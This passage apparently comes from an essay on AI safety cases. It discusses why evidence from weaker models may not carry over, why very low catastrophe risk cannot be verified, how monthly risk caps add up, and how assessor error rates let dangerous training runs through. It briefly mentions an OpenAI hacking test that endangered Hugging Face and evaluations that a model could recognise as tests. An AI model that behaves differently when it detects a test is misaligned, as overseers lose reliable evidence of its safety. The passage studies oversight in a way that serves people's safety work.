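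But the model doesn't exist before its training run, so nearly all the evidence comes from weaker models. The safety case depends on that evidence applying to the stronger model, and people disagree about whether it does. It can also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. A safety case written in June by the OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the hacking test might well have missed the danger to Hugging Face too.

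Assessors also cannot verify a very low risk by observation, because an industry that releases new models every few months will never have a long enough record without a catastrophe. An assessor's estimate of 1% is therefore an expert judgment, even if it looks like a measurement.

A cap on monthly risk can also allow a high total risk. Three companies that each stayed just under Gan's ceiling for 30 months would together run about a 77% risk of catastrophe. The policies in the simulations carry far less risk because they reach the ceiling only briefly, if at all. But a regulator who wants to limit total risk should cap it as well as the monthly rate.

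Even good assessors will approve some dangerous training runs. Suppose 10% of proposed runs are dangerous, and assessors reject 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. An approved run then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, well below the original 10%. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 approved runs is dangerous is about 39%.

Nobody knows whether real assessors would catch 80% of dangerous runs or 30%. One way to find out would be to give them safety cases with deliberate flaws, such as an evaluation that the model could easily recognize as a test, and count how many they reject. This would reveal careless assessors and let regulators compare methods of review. It would be less informative about flaws that neither the assessors nor the people testing them had imagined.
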